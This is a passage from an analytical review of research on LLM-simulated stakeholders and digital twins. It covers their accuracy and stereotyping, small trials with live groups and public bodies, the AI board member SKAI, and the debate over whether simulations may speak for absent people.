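| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. Correlation shows whether the twins put people in the right order. If two people answer 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 3 are each one point off, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows who scored higher. The 500 answers helped the model rank people a little better but hardly improved its accuracy.

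The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they simulated (0.252). They were closest to the answers of personas given only demographic facts (0.132), which suggests that the model relied on stereotypes despite having much better information. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

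Even the averages were only moderately accurate. They missed the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error in a survey of about ten people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

#### Evidence that interviews help

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports better results. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also completed surveys, then answered the same questions two weeks later so that the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each person and predicts their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American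 survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Agents given only demographic facts did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the agents' accuracy and people's consistency in repeating their own answers. It also reduced all three errors by half or more, but removed none of them.

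| Error | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong average: distance from the human average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Too little spread: standard deviation relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Stereotyped link: average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

A stereotype can appear in survey data as an exaggerated link between ideology and attitudes. Real conservatives and liberals differ, but the demographic agents' attitudes followed their ideology more than twice as closely as people's did.

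Fine-tuning an open model on other participants' interviews and answers raised accuracy to 75.2%, but only to 62.2% when the model was given only demographic facts. A shorter interview may be nearly as useful as a full one, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. But the remaining fifth came from all parts of a two-hour conversation, so it may contain more information than a 24-minute interview would.

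The gains did not extend to five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In these games, the agents with interviews and survey answers predicted people's choices no better than agents with demographic facts, and neither group was clearly more accurate than a guess that everyone would choose the average amount.

#### Predicting decisions from an interview

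A stakeholder's position on a hospital budget is more like a choice in such a game than an answer to an attitude survey, since it means giving up one thing to get another. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested decisions of this kind in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. After an hour-long written interview with an AI, 46 adults answered 25 dilemmas that made them trade off values or obligations. GPT-5 then predicted their answers.

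The AI model predicted people's answers correctly 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the majority's answer for everyone was correct 40.7% of the time. Follow-up questions tailored to the person worked no better than four fixed ones. With 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its results make a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

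Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, look in the transcripts for the cause of the wrong predictions. For 85% of these predictions, it found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. When it searched without knowing the answers, it found relevant material for 52% of the questions, but the option this material favoured matched the person's choice only 35% of the time. The majority's answer matched the person's choice for 48% of the same questions. People had described their values and habits in terms too general to settle a particular dilemma. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess their personality types.

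In a small group of errors, GPT-5 had the right evidence but misread it. It tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, when the real people had been pragmatic or had accepted a loss. This pattern matters for a simulated meeting. The study did not retest participants, so nobody knows how consistently they would have answered the dilemmas.

These results are compatible with Park and colleagues'. In their interviews, participants directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. An interview is useful when it covers what the model has to predict. To build an agent for N. MacNamara, a hospital should therefore ask what the nursing department gave up in the last budget round and why, rather than ask for a life story. Su and colleagues recommend questions of this kind,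 but the four fixed questions they used, which were a step in that direction, did not improve the predictions.

Giving an agent more text about its persona can also make its answers worse. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a written summary of each persona raised Qwen3.8's error against a published human result from 20.5 to 29.2, while GPT-5.4 did best with the summary. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a finding by L. Li and colleagues (2025) that bias grows as designers add more persona text written by a language model.

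### Virtual executives and stereotyped nurses

Senior managers rarely have time for a two-hour interview, but they leave a public record. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) collected interviews, news articles and annual-report letters of pharmaceutical chief executives. They used software to score these texts on five moral concerns (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). They then built four simulated versions of each of 25 executives from different combinations of biographical facts, texts and scores, and gave each version a questionnaire on the same five concerns.

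The version with biographical facts and scores, but no texts, matched the scores best, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 for four of the concerns and 0.18 for authority. The version with only the executives' own words showed little relation to the scores. The result mainly shows that agents can follow numbers in a prompt, because the questionnaire covered the same qualities that the prompt had specified.

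The next test used 181 virtual executives and six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. When the executives were prompted to use one moral score at a time, the estimated influence of four of the five moral concerns switched between positive and negative over five runs. Using all the scores together made the results more stable, but the moral concerns then explained at most 1.5% of the variation in the judgements.

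The human comparison group was 307 ordinary participants in an earlier study, not chief executives. The virtual executives gave less weight to avoiding harm than these participants did, which Garzon-Vico and colleagues interpret as a realistic "CEO flavor". The difference could equally be an error in the model, and telling which would require real executives' answers to the same dilemmas.

Direct comparisons of simulated and real nurses are harder to find, although a hospital simulation depends on such comparisons. Wang and colleagues' explanation of misportrayal implies that if much of the text about nurses comes from patients, journalists and scriptwriters, a nurse agent may resemble what outsiders think of nurses. It might defer to physicians, talk about compassion more than budgets, or be female by default.

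A designer can check for stereotyping with simple tests. The designer can give the same argument to an agent called a nurse and an agent called a physician, and count how often each withdraws it after an objection. The designer can also identify the head of nursing and the head of medicine only by initials, without pronouns, and see whether the other agents call the first "she" and the second "he". Changing only an agent's first name would show whether gender affects how firmly it bargains.

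These tests can show that a title or a name changes an agent's behaviour, but not that the change is wrong. Nurses in some hospitals do defer to physicians. The agent's deference is a stereotype when it exceeds that of the real nurses, so the hospital would need to count deference in its own meetings the same way to compare the two.

### One model behind every seat

Most simulated panels run every role on the same model. If that model misjudges how hospital staff feel about a reorganisation, all five agents are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this reduces the value of having five voices. Suppose n voices each estimate the same quantity, with errors of equal size, and the errors of any two voices have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

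n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent voices.

For example, five agents whose errors correlate at 0.8 carry as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2 independent agents. Adding more barely helps, since even a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 1.25 independent agents. If the correlation were 0.4, five agents would be equivalent to about 1.9.

The 0.8 is invented, but there is evidence that the errors overlap a good deal. Park and colleagues' demographic agents gave the same answer as a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time, and the same answer as the person they represented 61% of the time. For agents given interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%. Good information about each individual therefore makes the agents more accurate and less like one another.

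Real executives share errors too, because they read the same papers and work in the same place. The formula also applies only to estimates, so five agents with highly correlated errors could still raise five different objections. But it would be a mistake to treat a unanimous vote of five agents as five pieces of evidence that a plan will work.

Putting several models on one panel should reduce the overlap. The nine models in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' game cooperated at very different rates, so they do not all share the same habits, although the researchers ran each model separately. Jang and colleagues' reactor poll gives a rough idea of what mixing models could achieve. Initial support for resuming construction averaged 54.8% across their six models, close to the real panel's 57.0%, because some models' estimates were too high and others' too low.

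After discussion, the same average is 41.5%, while the real figure was 59.2%. By then all six models were too low, and averaging cannot correct an error that every model shares. The hospital could run the St. Francis roles on several models to see which conclusions depend on the choice of model, but agreement between the models would not prove that real staff would agree.

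## Trials with live groups, and use by public bodies and boards

A stakeholder agent's errors may do less harm in a group's discussion of a decision than in a forecast, because the group can reject a poor objection. But the group might also give the agent's views too much weight, or conclude that it has heard from the people the agent simulates. A few small trials have tested such agents with real groups.

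### The Empty Chair

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) reports a test of a tool at a three-day student assembly in the United States, where 19 delegates discussed how their university should become more sustainable. Citizens' assemblies usually draw members by lot to resemble the wider population, but this one took volunteers. As a result, nearly everyone was young, educated and already committed to the environment, and the university's staff and neighbours were absent. Students at an earlier assembly had tried to play absent people and found it hard to do convincingly.

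Software transcribed each small group's conversation and sent the text to GPT-4o, which wrote biographies of three people whose perspectives were missing. The prompt excluded undergraduates and required at least one person with little interest in sustainability. The delegates read the biographies and chose one person to explore. The model, instructed not to be too polite or positive, then wrote about 150 words each on what that person would agree with, disagree with and find missing in the discussion. It could also write a question from that person for a panel of experts the delegates were about to meet.

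The model therefore selected the missing stakeholders and generated their views. They were often owners of small local businesses or maintenance staff who would have to carry out the projects. One simulated owner complained that the students had ignored what their ideas would cost local firms.

Four groups of four or five people held a discussion for half an hour without the tool, then used it for another half hour. In a survey, they rated it 6.16 for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, apparently on a seven-point scale. One delegate said that a business owner called Tony did care about climate change but couldn't afford to put it first. Facilitators said the tool helped delegates explore views they had missed and be more candid with one another.

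The questions for the experts provide the clearest evidence of influence. Two groups proposed questions about small businesses that closely followed the model's suggestions. The delegates rejected most of its other questions, and some said they were too general or repeated the group's own. The prompt's instruction to keep questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the person's background probably contributed to this. Removing that instruction would be an easy way to test this.

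The complaint about over-reliance is harder to address. One delegate feared that organisers would use the tool as a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people, and suggested that it should raise missing points without attaching them to invented characters. Other delegates liked the biographies because they made a problem feel real. This is also a danger, because a biography adds nothing to an argument about costs except the impression that somebody holds it. Organisers could have invited the real maintenance staff, who worked on the same campus. Fulay and Roy did not ask any staff or business owners whether the simulated ones represented them fairly.

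Delegates also reported more empathy for people with different views on sustainability after the first day, with the average rising from 5.47 to 6.11. They had spent the day in other discussions too, so the tool may have contributed little to the increase.

### Digital representatives in Rotterdam

Fulay and Roy's characters came from the model's general knowledge. In *Filling the Empty Chair*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Blom (2025) tried to build agents from what Rotterdam residents had said. City officials summarise the views they collect from residents, and much of the detail is lost. In one consultation on housing, children's detailed ideas became three general recommendations.

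Blom built what the thesis calls digital representatives for four topics, using different material each time.

| Topic | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turning parking spaces into terraces | Invented council minutes and real neighbourhood statistics | Relevant arguments, but superficial and too formal for a neighbourhood debate |
| Vroesenpark playground | 240 questionnaires, statistics and city reports | Too little detail; limited practical value for the department concerned |
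| The Reyeroord neighbourhood | A 30-minute documentary | More detailed answers, but mostly the views of the "usual suspects", according to the neighbourhood's manager |
| Neighbourhood hubs | Twelve half-hour interviews | More nuanced answers, some of which influenced officials' discussions |

The playground agents were based on thin records, and Blom acknowledges that the model filled many of the gaps itself. One agent was Sophie, a 15-year-old with divorced parents, a weekend job in a coffee shop and an interest in photography. Questionnaires about play equipment are unlikely to have contained any of those details. Better records were hard to get because the city rarely kept residents' own words, contracts with outside firms restricted the use of raw data, and privacy rules barred officials from sending it to external AI services.

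For the last topic, Blom interviewed twelve young adults about their work, homes and use of community spaces, and built the agents from the unedited transcripts. About 28 civil servants then took part in four sessions on what else the city's 39 neighbourhood hubs could offer young people. The participants first chatted with the agents individually, then held a group discussion in which the agents spoke aloud, each in its own voice. Blom decided when the agents spoke.

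When one group focused on social activities, an agent called Daan objected that a quiet, professional place to work mattered more. Civil servants recognised this need from their own experience and adjusted their thinking. In another exchange, they doubted that quiet work and social activities could share a building. An agent's reply led them to discuss more flexible layouts.

Blom concludes that an agent's value depends on its source material, and that ordinary municipal documents are inadequate. This is plausible and fits Park and colleagues' finding that interviews make simulated individuals more accurate. But Blom did not compare the two kinds of agent directly. The agents dealt with different topics at different stages of the project, and the technology improved in between. A fairer test would build one agent from a set of interviews and another from the official summary of the same interviews,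 then ask the interviewees which answers they recognised as their own.

Other features of the trial probably helped the agents. Blom conducted the interviews, built the agents, ran the sessions and analysed the results. The interviewees came from Blom's social circle. The civil servants knew little about the issue beforehand, which may have made them easier to persuade. Blom judged that the agents' answers generally matched the interviews, but did not check this systematically.

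The civil servants worried that the model would invent opinions, that colleagues would stop visiting neighbourhoods, and that residents would see the agents as another way for the city to avoid contact with them. Some said the agents' answers soon became repetitive. Officials who often met residents were more critical than those who rarely did. If that pattern holds elsewhere, simulated residents will most impress officials who have little contact with real ones and are therefore least able to spot the agents' mistakes.

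Some participants wanted the agents to present a single compromise. One asked how to decide when all six perspectives counted equally. A compromise would be easier to use, but it would hide the disagreements that had made the agents useful. It also might not be a compromise between residents' views, because agents in the electric-car and Korean debates often drifted towards a position the model was already biased towards.

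### Adding perspectives or seeking agreement

Neither trial had a comparison condition. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compared two kinds of AI participant in discussions of Dutch climate policy. It examined group polarisation, the tendency of a group that already leans one way to lean further after talking. This may happen because members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, or because they move towards the majority to fit in.

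The first AI introduced missing perspectives. Its personas came from a national consultation with more than 12,000 participants. Software grouped people who had given similar answers, and a language model wrote a profile of each group's attitudes, motives and arguments. During a discussion, the AI compared the conversation with these profiles and picked the perspective that was most clearly missing. It identified what such a person would dispute, searched a collection of documents for evidence, and posted a description of the person along with counterarguments. It also kept a record of earlier personas and arguments to avoid repeating them.

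The second AI searched the same documents but looked for common ground. It summarised what the group agreed on, listed the remaining disagreements and suggested a compromise or a next step. Both AIs ran on DeepSeek-V4.

Sixteen master's students took part in four groups of four. Each group held two 15-minute online discussions, one with each AI. One discussion was about requiring homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other about expanding wind power in the North Sea. Five times in each discussion, the students chatted for two and a half minutes, and then the chat froze for half a minute while the AI posted its message. The students gave their own position before and after.

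With the AI that added perspectives, fewer students moved further in their group's original direction and more kept their original position than with the other AI. About the same number moved against their group's original direction with each AI. Most groups' average positions became more moderate with the AI that added perspectives. But with the other AI, two of the four groups became more extreme, most clearly one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start.

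With four groups, these results could easily be due to chance. If each group had been equally likely to become more or less moderate whatever the AI did, most of them (at least three) would have become more moderate 31% of the time. The groups also started from different positions, and Xia and colleagues describe their findings as descriptive, not conclusive.

The students rated the first AI higher for helping them understand other opinions, consider the public good and prevent a few people from dominating. They rated the second higher for finding common ground, and there was no significant difference in ratings of how equally and respectfully people treated opposing opinions. Some of the questions came from the Discourse Quality Index, but the scores reflect the students' impressions, not coders' judgements.

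No group talked without an AI, so it is unclear whether the second AI pushed two groups towards the extreme or failed to stop a shift that would have happened anyway. Less polarisation is also not always an improvement. A committee may have good reasons for its shared view, and an AI that always argues for the missing side could weaken a sound decision.

The experiment also leaves open whether the personas were necessary, because the first AI supplied new arguments, evidence and an imagined person together. Students rated its effect on the balance of arguments at 5.17, compared with 3.98 for the second AI. The gap was smaller for relieving pressure to agree with the group (4.50 compared with 3.86). This suggests that the arguments mattered more than the imagined people. Posting the same counterarguments without a persona would test both this and the delegate's proposal to supply missing points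 without invented characters.

### Synthetic public opinion and a way to score it

Governments could use simulated citizens on a much larger scale. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to policies, such as rural voters' response to a climate law or a neighbourhood's response to new planning rules. But it names no agency that does so and no decision that changed as a result, so it is evidence of interest more than of established practice.

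A government that wanted to do this would need to know whether a model's estimates were accurate. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs large public consultations about AI, has proposed a test in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* (DTEF). The model receives a description of a demographic group and that group's real answers to some survey questions, then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a question it has not seen.

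In one example, the model is told that 70% of young urban women in the United States find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable and that 40% are neutral about a bond with a fictional character. It must then predict their views on emotional bonds with AI chatbots. The evaluator compares the prediction with real answers from surveys of thousands of people around the world. The framework tests how accurate the model is, how well it uses new information about a group, and whether it predicts some populations better than others.

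Scoring the whole distribution of answers is better than checking only the most common one, because it penalises a model that predicts the majority view but misses the opposition. Testing each group separately also matters, since a good average for a hospital's nurses could hide poor predictions for night staff or recent recruits.

The announcement describes a way to test models' accuracy but reports no scores. The test asks a model for percentages in one request, whereas a simulated meeting has separate agents play the group's members. A model can describe a divided group correctly even when those agents would all give the same answer. A high score would therefore support using a model to estimate opinion, but it wouldn't validate a debate between agents. The model also starts from a group's real answers, so anyone who relies on such a score still needs some survey data about the people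 concerned.

### An AI system with a board seat in Kazakhstan

The best-known case of AI in a boardroom is SKAI, an AI system that Kazakhstan's state holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, presented in October 2025 as an independent member of its board with voting rights. Samruk-Kazyna controls much of the country's oil, uranium, rail and power industries. According to its *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses the company's regulations, board decisions since 2008 and other internal material. The aim was to make governance more transparent and decisions better informed. According to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025), SKAI can vote on strategic and financial questions. Fergana, a regional news agency, asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

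*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's official account of SKAI's first meeting, describes a modest role for SKAI. It reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. The account does not describe SKAI voting, disagreeing with anyone or changing a decision.

SKAI is an AI adviser with a vote. It is not a stakeholder agent, because its owners don't claim that it speaks for railway workers, taxpayers or anyone else. This affects how it can be checked. Purchases were 411 billion tenge the year before, so anyone can confirm the 75% rise. The same account lists 7,227 contracts, up from 414, with slightly fewer producers. This is either a misprint or a change that a director ought to query, and the contracts themselves would show which. If an agent playing St.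 Francis's nurses said that they would reject a new rota, no document could confirm it, and somebody would have to ask the nurses.

An AI adviser can also start speaking for people without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a hospital's AI system correctly advises that a plan would add two night shifts a month. If it adds that nurses will accept the shifts in return for higher pay, it is now representing the nurses, and its accuracy about the number of shifts is no reason to trust its claim about what they will accept.

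SKAI's independence is also open to question. Companies appoint independent directors partly for their outside judgement, but SKAI draws heavily on the fund's own records and uses computers run by one of the fund's companies. A system that learns from a board's past decisions may tend to approve of similar ones.

Little public evidence shows whether SKAI has improved the fund's governance. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the authorities detained the fund's chief executive in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The next month, the country's president called the fund a symbol of inefficiency and ordered proposals for reform. These events don't prove that SKAI failed, since the fund's problems may be years old. To judge SKAI's influence, outsiders would need to see its votes alongside those of the human directors,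 including any dissents.

### Shadow boards and hospitals

A shadow board discusses the same questions as the real board but has no power to decide them. Companies have often filled shadow boards with younger employees. A company could instead give the next meeting's papers to AI agents and show the directors the agents' objections. The INSEAD and Wharton experiment can't show whether directors make better decisions after hearing such objections, because its AI board met separately from the human ones.

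Some AI shadow boards would consist of advisers, such as a generic finance expert, which only have to find real problems in the board papers. Others would consist of stakeholder agents. For example, a manager might rehearse a proposal with an agent that imitates the company's own finance director, and that agent has to raise the objections the director would raise.

A company could cheaply test how well the agents imitate its directors by saving the agents' objections before a meeting and comparing them with the directors' own. If the agents raise twelve objections, the directors raise eight, and five appear on both lists, the agents have anticipated 63% of the directors' objections. The directors could then say whether the agents' other seven objections were useful or a waste of time. To find out whether the personas helped, the company could also ask the same model, without personas, for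 twelve objections to the board papers.

As of December 2026, there is no documented case of a hospital or health system using stakeholder agents in a real board or committee decision. The simulated ventilator committee and surgical department were research exercises, and no patient's care depended on them. A hospital that tried the idea at St. Francis would have no published results from a similar institution to guide it.

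### What small trials can show

A single trial can show that something is possible. The student assembly shows that a simulated business owner's concern can reach a real list of questions, and Rotterdam shows that officials may reconsider a plan after an agent objects. Small trials are also good for finding faults. If several people independently call the agents repetitive or too general, the designer has a problem to fix, even if few people took part.

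Favourable ratings are weaker evidence, because a new tool attracts interest for its own sake and participants may be polite to the researcher who built it. Any activity that makes a group spend half an hour thinking about absent people might also broaden its discussion. Fulay and Roy suggest comparing their tool with role-play. A simpler comparison would be a facilitator who asks who is missing and what they would say.

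The effective sample sizes are also smaller than the number of participants, because people in the same group influence one another. The student assembly, the Rotterdam sessions and the climate experiment each involved only four groups. If students' answers within a group of four correlate at 0.3, for example, the sixteen students in the climate experiment provide about as much information as 16 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 8.4 independent people. Recruiting more groups would help more than making the groups larger.

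A stronger trial could give the same staffing proposal to several dozen hospital committees, randomly assigned to hear a simulated nurse, read the same objections in a plain list, or meet a real nurse. Judges who did not know which group each committee was in could count the problems it dealt with in its final plan. The researchers could also test for over-reliance by offering the first two groups a meeting with real nurses before they decide and counting how many committees accept.

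## The dispute over letting simulations speak for absent people

A simulated nurse could say exactly what real nurses would say and still have no right to speak for them. Greater accuracy would resolve some objections to simulated stakeholders, but others concern standing, meaning who is entitled to take part in a decision. One way to separate the two kinds is to suppose that a simulation is perfectly accurate and see which objections remain.

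### The case for filling an empty seat

In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (*Journal of Deliberative Democracy*, 2026), Rountree and Gastil propose running simulated deliberations to complement real ones. They argue that real processes leave people out, that some decisions cannot wait for a proper public discussion, and that a simulation can help people judge an issue without deciding it for them.

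Real processes leave people out, since few ever sit on a citizens' assembly. Many people also doubt that consultation has any effect. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Simulated voices would not remove that doubt, because it is about whether governments act on what they hear.

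Whether simulating an absent group is better than leaving it out depends on whether the group would otherwise have been absent. Rountree and Gastil give the example of a class discussion in a homogeneous community. They would add simulated participants to human discussions only when the stakes are low, and never as a substitute for trying to recruit marginalised groups. An organiser who could phone members of the absent group should compare the simulation with phoning them, rather than with leaving them out. A simulation can also hide the fact that a group is missing, and may repeat the outsiders' stereotypes that Wang and colleagues measured.

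Rountree and Gastil illustrate the shortage of time with the example of a public health official in New Zealand planning for the next pandemic. The official tests simulated discussions in advance, revising the prompts until they reflect the country's main cultural and political divisions. When a dangerous virus appears, a new simulation about quarantine, travel and vaccination takes minutes. A model summarises the transcript in five pages, the official edits the summary for an hour, and real communities comment on it, all within 72 hours. By contrast, Oregon's citizens' assembly on recovery from Covid-19 met in July and August 2020, when disputes over public safety and personal liberty were already well under way.

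The plan's main strength is that real people still have a say. But they respond to a model-written draft, which may determine which problems they discuss. The Korean citizen agents greatly exaggerated how much the public agreed, and a summary with the same fault would hide the disputes that most needed attention. Jang and colleagues conclude that their results are a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. The official could reduce the risk by asking communities an open question before showing them the summary. By planning ahead, the official could also recruit a standing panel of real people willing to answer at short notice, so a shortage of time isn't in itself a reason to simulate them.

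The article's other main use for simulations is training facilitators, who keep a discussion fair and on topic. A trainee watches a simulated discussion, interrupts at any moment, and sees whether the participants follow, ignore or misunderstand the intervention. The simulated participants then fill in a survey about the trainee's fairness, and the trainee can try again with the same group. Afterwards, an experienced facilitator explains what real people might have done differently. Nobody claims that these simulated participants speak for real people, so the main objection is about accuracy. If the agents never talk over one another, trainees may be unprepared for discussions where people do.

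Rountree and Gastil are less consistent about replacement. They write that AI should not replace engaging real people on issues that affect them, but they also suggest that local governments and organisations that are short of money could use simulations in place of advisory citizens' assemblies. A council that simulates an assembly because it cannot afford a real one has no human deliberation for the simulation to support.

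*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) raises the more ambitious possibility that a language model might judge a dispute more impartially than anyone with a stake in it. The model has no class, race or childhood of its own, but it has learned from the writing of people in many social positions. Neuman warns that it may still reflect the interests of the institutions that built it. Even an impartial model would be better suited to arbitrating a dispute than to representing one side. In a discussion of nurses' shifts, for example, the nurses want a representative who takes their side, preferably someone who will work those shifts.

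### Authorisation and accountability

Elected representatives get their authority from the people they represent, who can take it away, whereas a stakeholder agent gets its role from a designer. The people it portrays may not know it exists. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habermolt* that people cannot see, sanction or correct the systems that simulate them, even when those systems affect their lives.

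Even a perfectly accurate simulation would be open to this objection, just as knowing exactly how a neighbour will vote does not entitle someone to cast the neighbour's ballot. Some researchers, however, define representation mainly by its results. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) train agents to express particular people's preferences in a group decision. According to Low and colleagues, the standard Jarrett's team uses is that the group should reach the outcome it would have reached with the person present. An agent could always meet that standard and still leave the person unable to refuse a deal or dismiss the agent.

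The objection is much weaker when an agent only raises an argument. A committee member needs no permission from nurses to suggest that they will worry about patient handovers, and neither does an agent. But making a promise, accepting a compromise or casting a vote on the nurses' behalf requires authority.

One reply is to let people authorise their own agents. Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps a written record of the user's views and joins discussions in the user's absence. The agent submits an opinion and ranks proposed group statements. The user can edit or withdraw the agent's opinions, and a weekly email highlights a recent contribution that seems likely to misrepresent the user.

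People rarely used these powers. Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but some agents' opinions seem to have reflected the model more than the user. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. The right to correct an agent gives people some control even if they seldom use it, but errors can go unnoticed if nobody checks for them.

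### The worth of taking part

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues review 16 proposals and products for replacing human participants in research and technology development with AI. They separate practical obstacles, such as invented facts and missing minority opinions, from conflicts that they think no improvement in the models can remove.

The dispute is mainly about power. Agnew and colleagues draw on Sherry Arnstein's work on public planning to argue that participation should give people influence over a process as well as collect their views. A human participant can withhold information, leave, complain, or report wrongdoing to a regulator or a journalist. People lose these powers when an AI agent takes their place, even if it predicts their answers well.

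Participation can also change the people who take part. Rountree and Gastil cite studies in which real deliberation increased people's knowledge of an issue, trust in politics and concern for the public good. They accept that a simulation with no humans in it will produce none of these benefits. Nurses, for example, would miss out on them even if a simulation perfectly predicted what they would conclude after a day of discussion.

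How much people lose when a simulation speaks for them depends on the process. Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* notes that much legally required consultation only gathers responses to a question that officials have already framed. Someone who would have filled in a form and heard nothing more loses little influence if a model predicts their answers correctly. Some people may also prefer to spend their time on other things. Agnew and colleagues accept that participants may wish to give up their role, but say that organisers should ask them.

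Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers understand participants partly by imagining themselves in the participants' place. If an alien clicked a mouse to rate two websites, a researcher could not be sure that it preferred either. Agnew and colleagues consider this another problem that better models cannot solve. That seems too strong for prediction. If an agent had correctly predicted many of the nurses' past choices, a hospital could reasonably take its next prediction seriously, although the hospital might still not understand the nurses' reasons.

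*Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025), from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, gives a further reason to ask people directly. One of the main purposes of public engagement is to discover experiences that nobody has documented. A model has little chance of reproducing a problem on the night shift that no nurse has ever described in writing, although a perfect simulation would in principle include it.

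### An excuse for not asking

A simulation may also make it easier to leave people out. Partnership on AI observes that organisations see synthetic participants as a way to avoid the difficult choice of which groups to consult. In Agnew and colleagues' review, 14 of the 16 sources gave speed or scale as a reason for substitution, and eight gave lower cost. These are reasons to replace people, since adding simulated participants to a meeting with real ones saves no time or money.

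Feofanov (2026), in *The Synthetic Public*, warns of a closed loop in which authorities rely on data about a public opinion that they or their contractors constructed, and stop seeing real problems. Saura García (2025), in *Synthetification of public opinion*, writes that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from real content.

Feofanov's critique covers bot farms and deepfakes as well as simulated voters, which weakens it as an argument against simulation in general. A bot farm deceives people about how many others hold a view, whereas a council can simulate its residents openly. But the loop can close without deception if officials trust a simulation and stop checking it.

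A more accurate simulation would give a council a more tempting excuse not to consult its residents, because officials would already have a good idea of what residents think. But the residents would still have no part in the decision.

This objection is a prediction about how organisations will behave, and the evidence for it is mostly stated motives and fears, including those of participants in the student assembly and the Rotterdam trial. Organisations could reduce the risk by setting the date of the real consultation before running a simulation.

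### Who writes the preferences

Designers can steer a result through the preferences they assign. Suppose a hospital can offer its nurses either a pay rise or an end to compulsory overtime, and a designer divides 100 points between the two. With 52 points on overtime and 48 on pay, the nurse agent chooses to end overtime. Moving five points to pay reverses its choice, and a board would have no reason to suspect either division. Leaving an issue out can matter even more. If the nurses most want the right to refuse an unsafe number of patients and the designer doesn't list it, the agent may never ask for it.

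A perfectly accurate simulation would have the right weights, but its owner could still choose which nurse to simulate, which options to offer and which run to report. Suppose the real nursing director is undecided and would accept a plan in 30% of meetings, and the simulation reproduces this exactly. A manager who runs it five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one acceptance to show the board.

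The designer also decides what the agent should represent. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an AI delegate, which reflects how people would vote, from a trustee, which acts in their best interests even when these differ from their immediate preferences. If nurses like 12-hour shifts and the designer thinks shorter ones are healthier, a trustee agent would argue for shorter shifts on the nurses' behalf, against their wishes. Even a perfect prediction of the nurses' votes would not show which kind of agent to build. Elected representatives who act as trustees have similar freedom, but voters can remove them.

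In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that simulations can make political questions look technical and move authority from accountable policymakers to modelling teams and their clients. How much a hospital owes its night staff is partly a question of fairness, but a table of weights makes it look like a question of measurement. Survey designers have some of the same power because they choose the questions, but a respondent can object that those are the wrong questions.

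### Guidance on disclosure and consent

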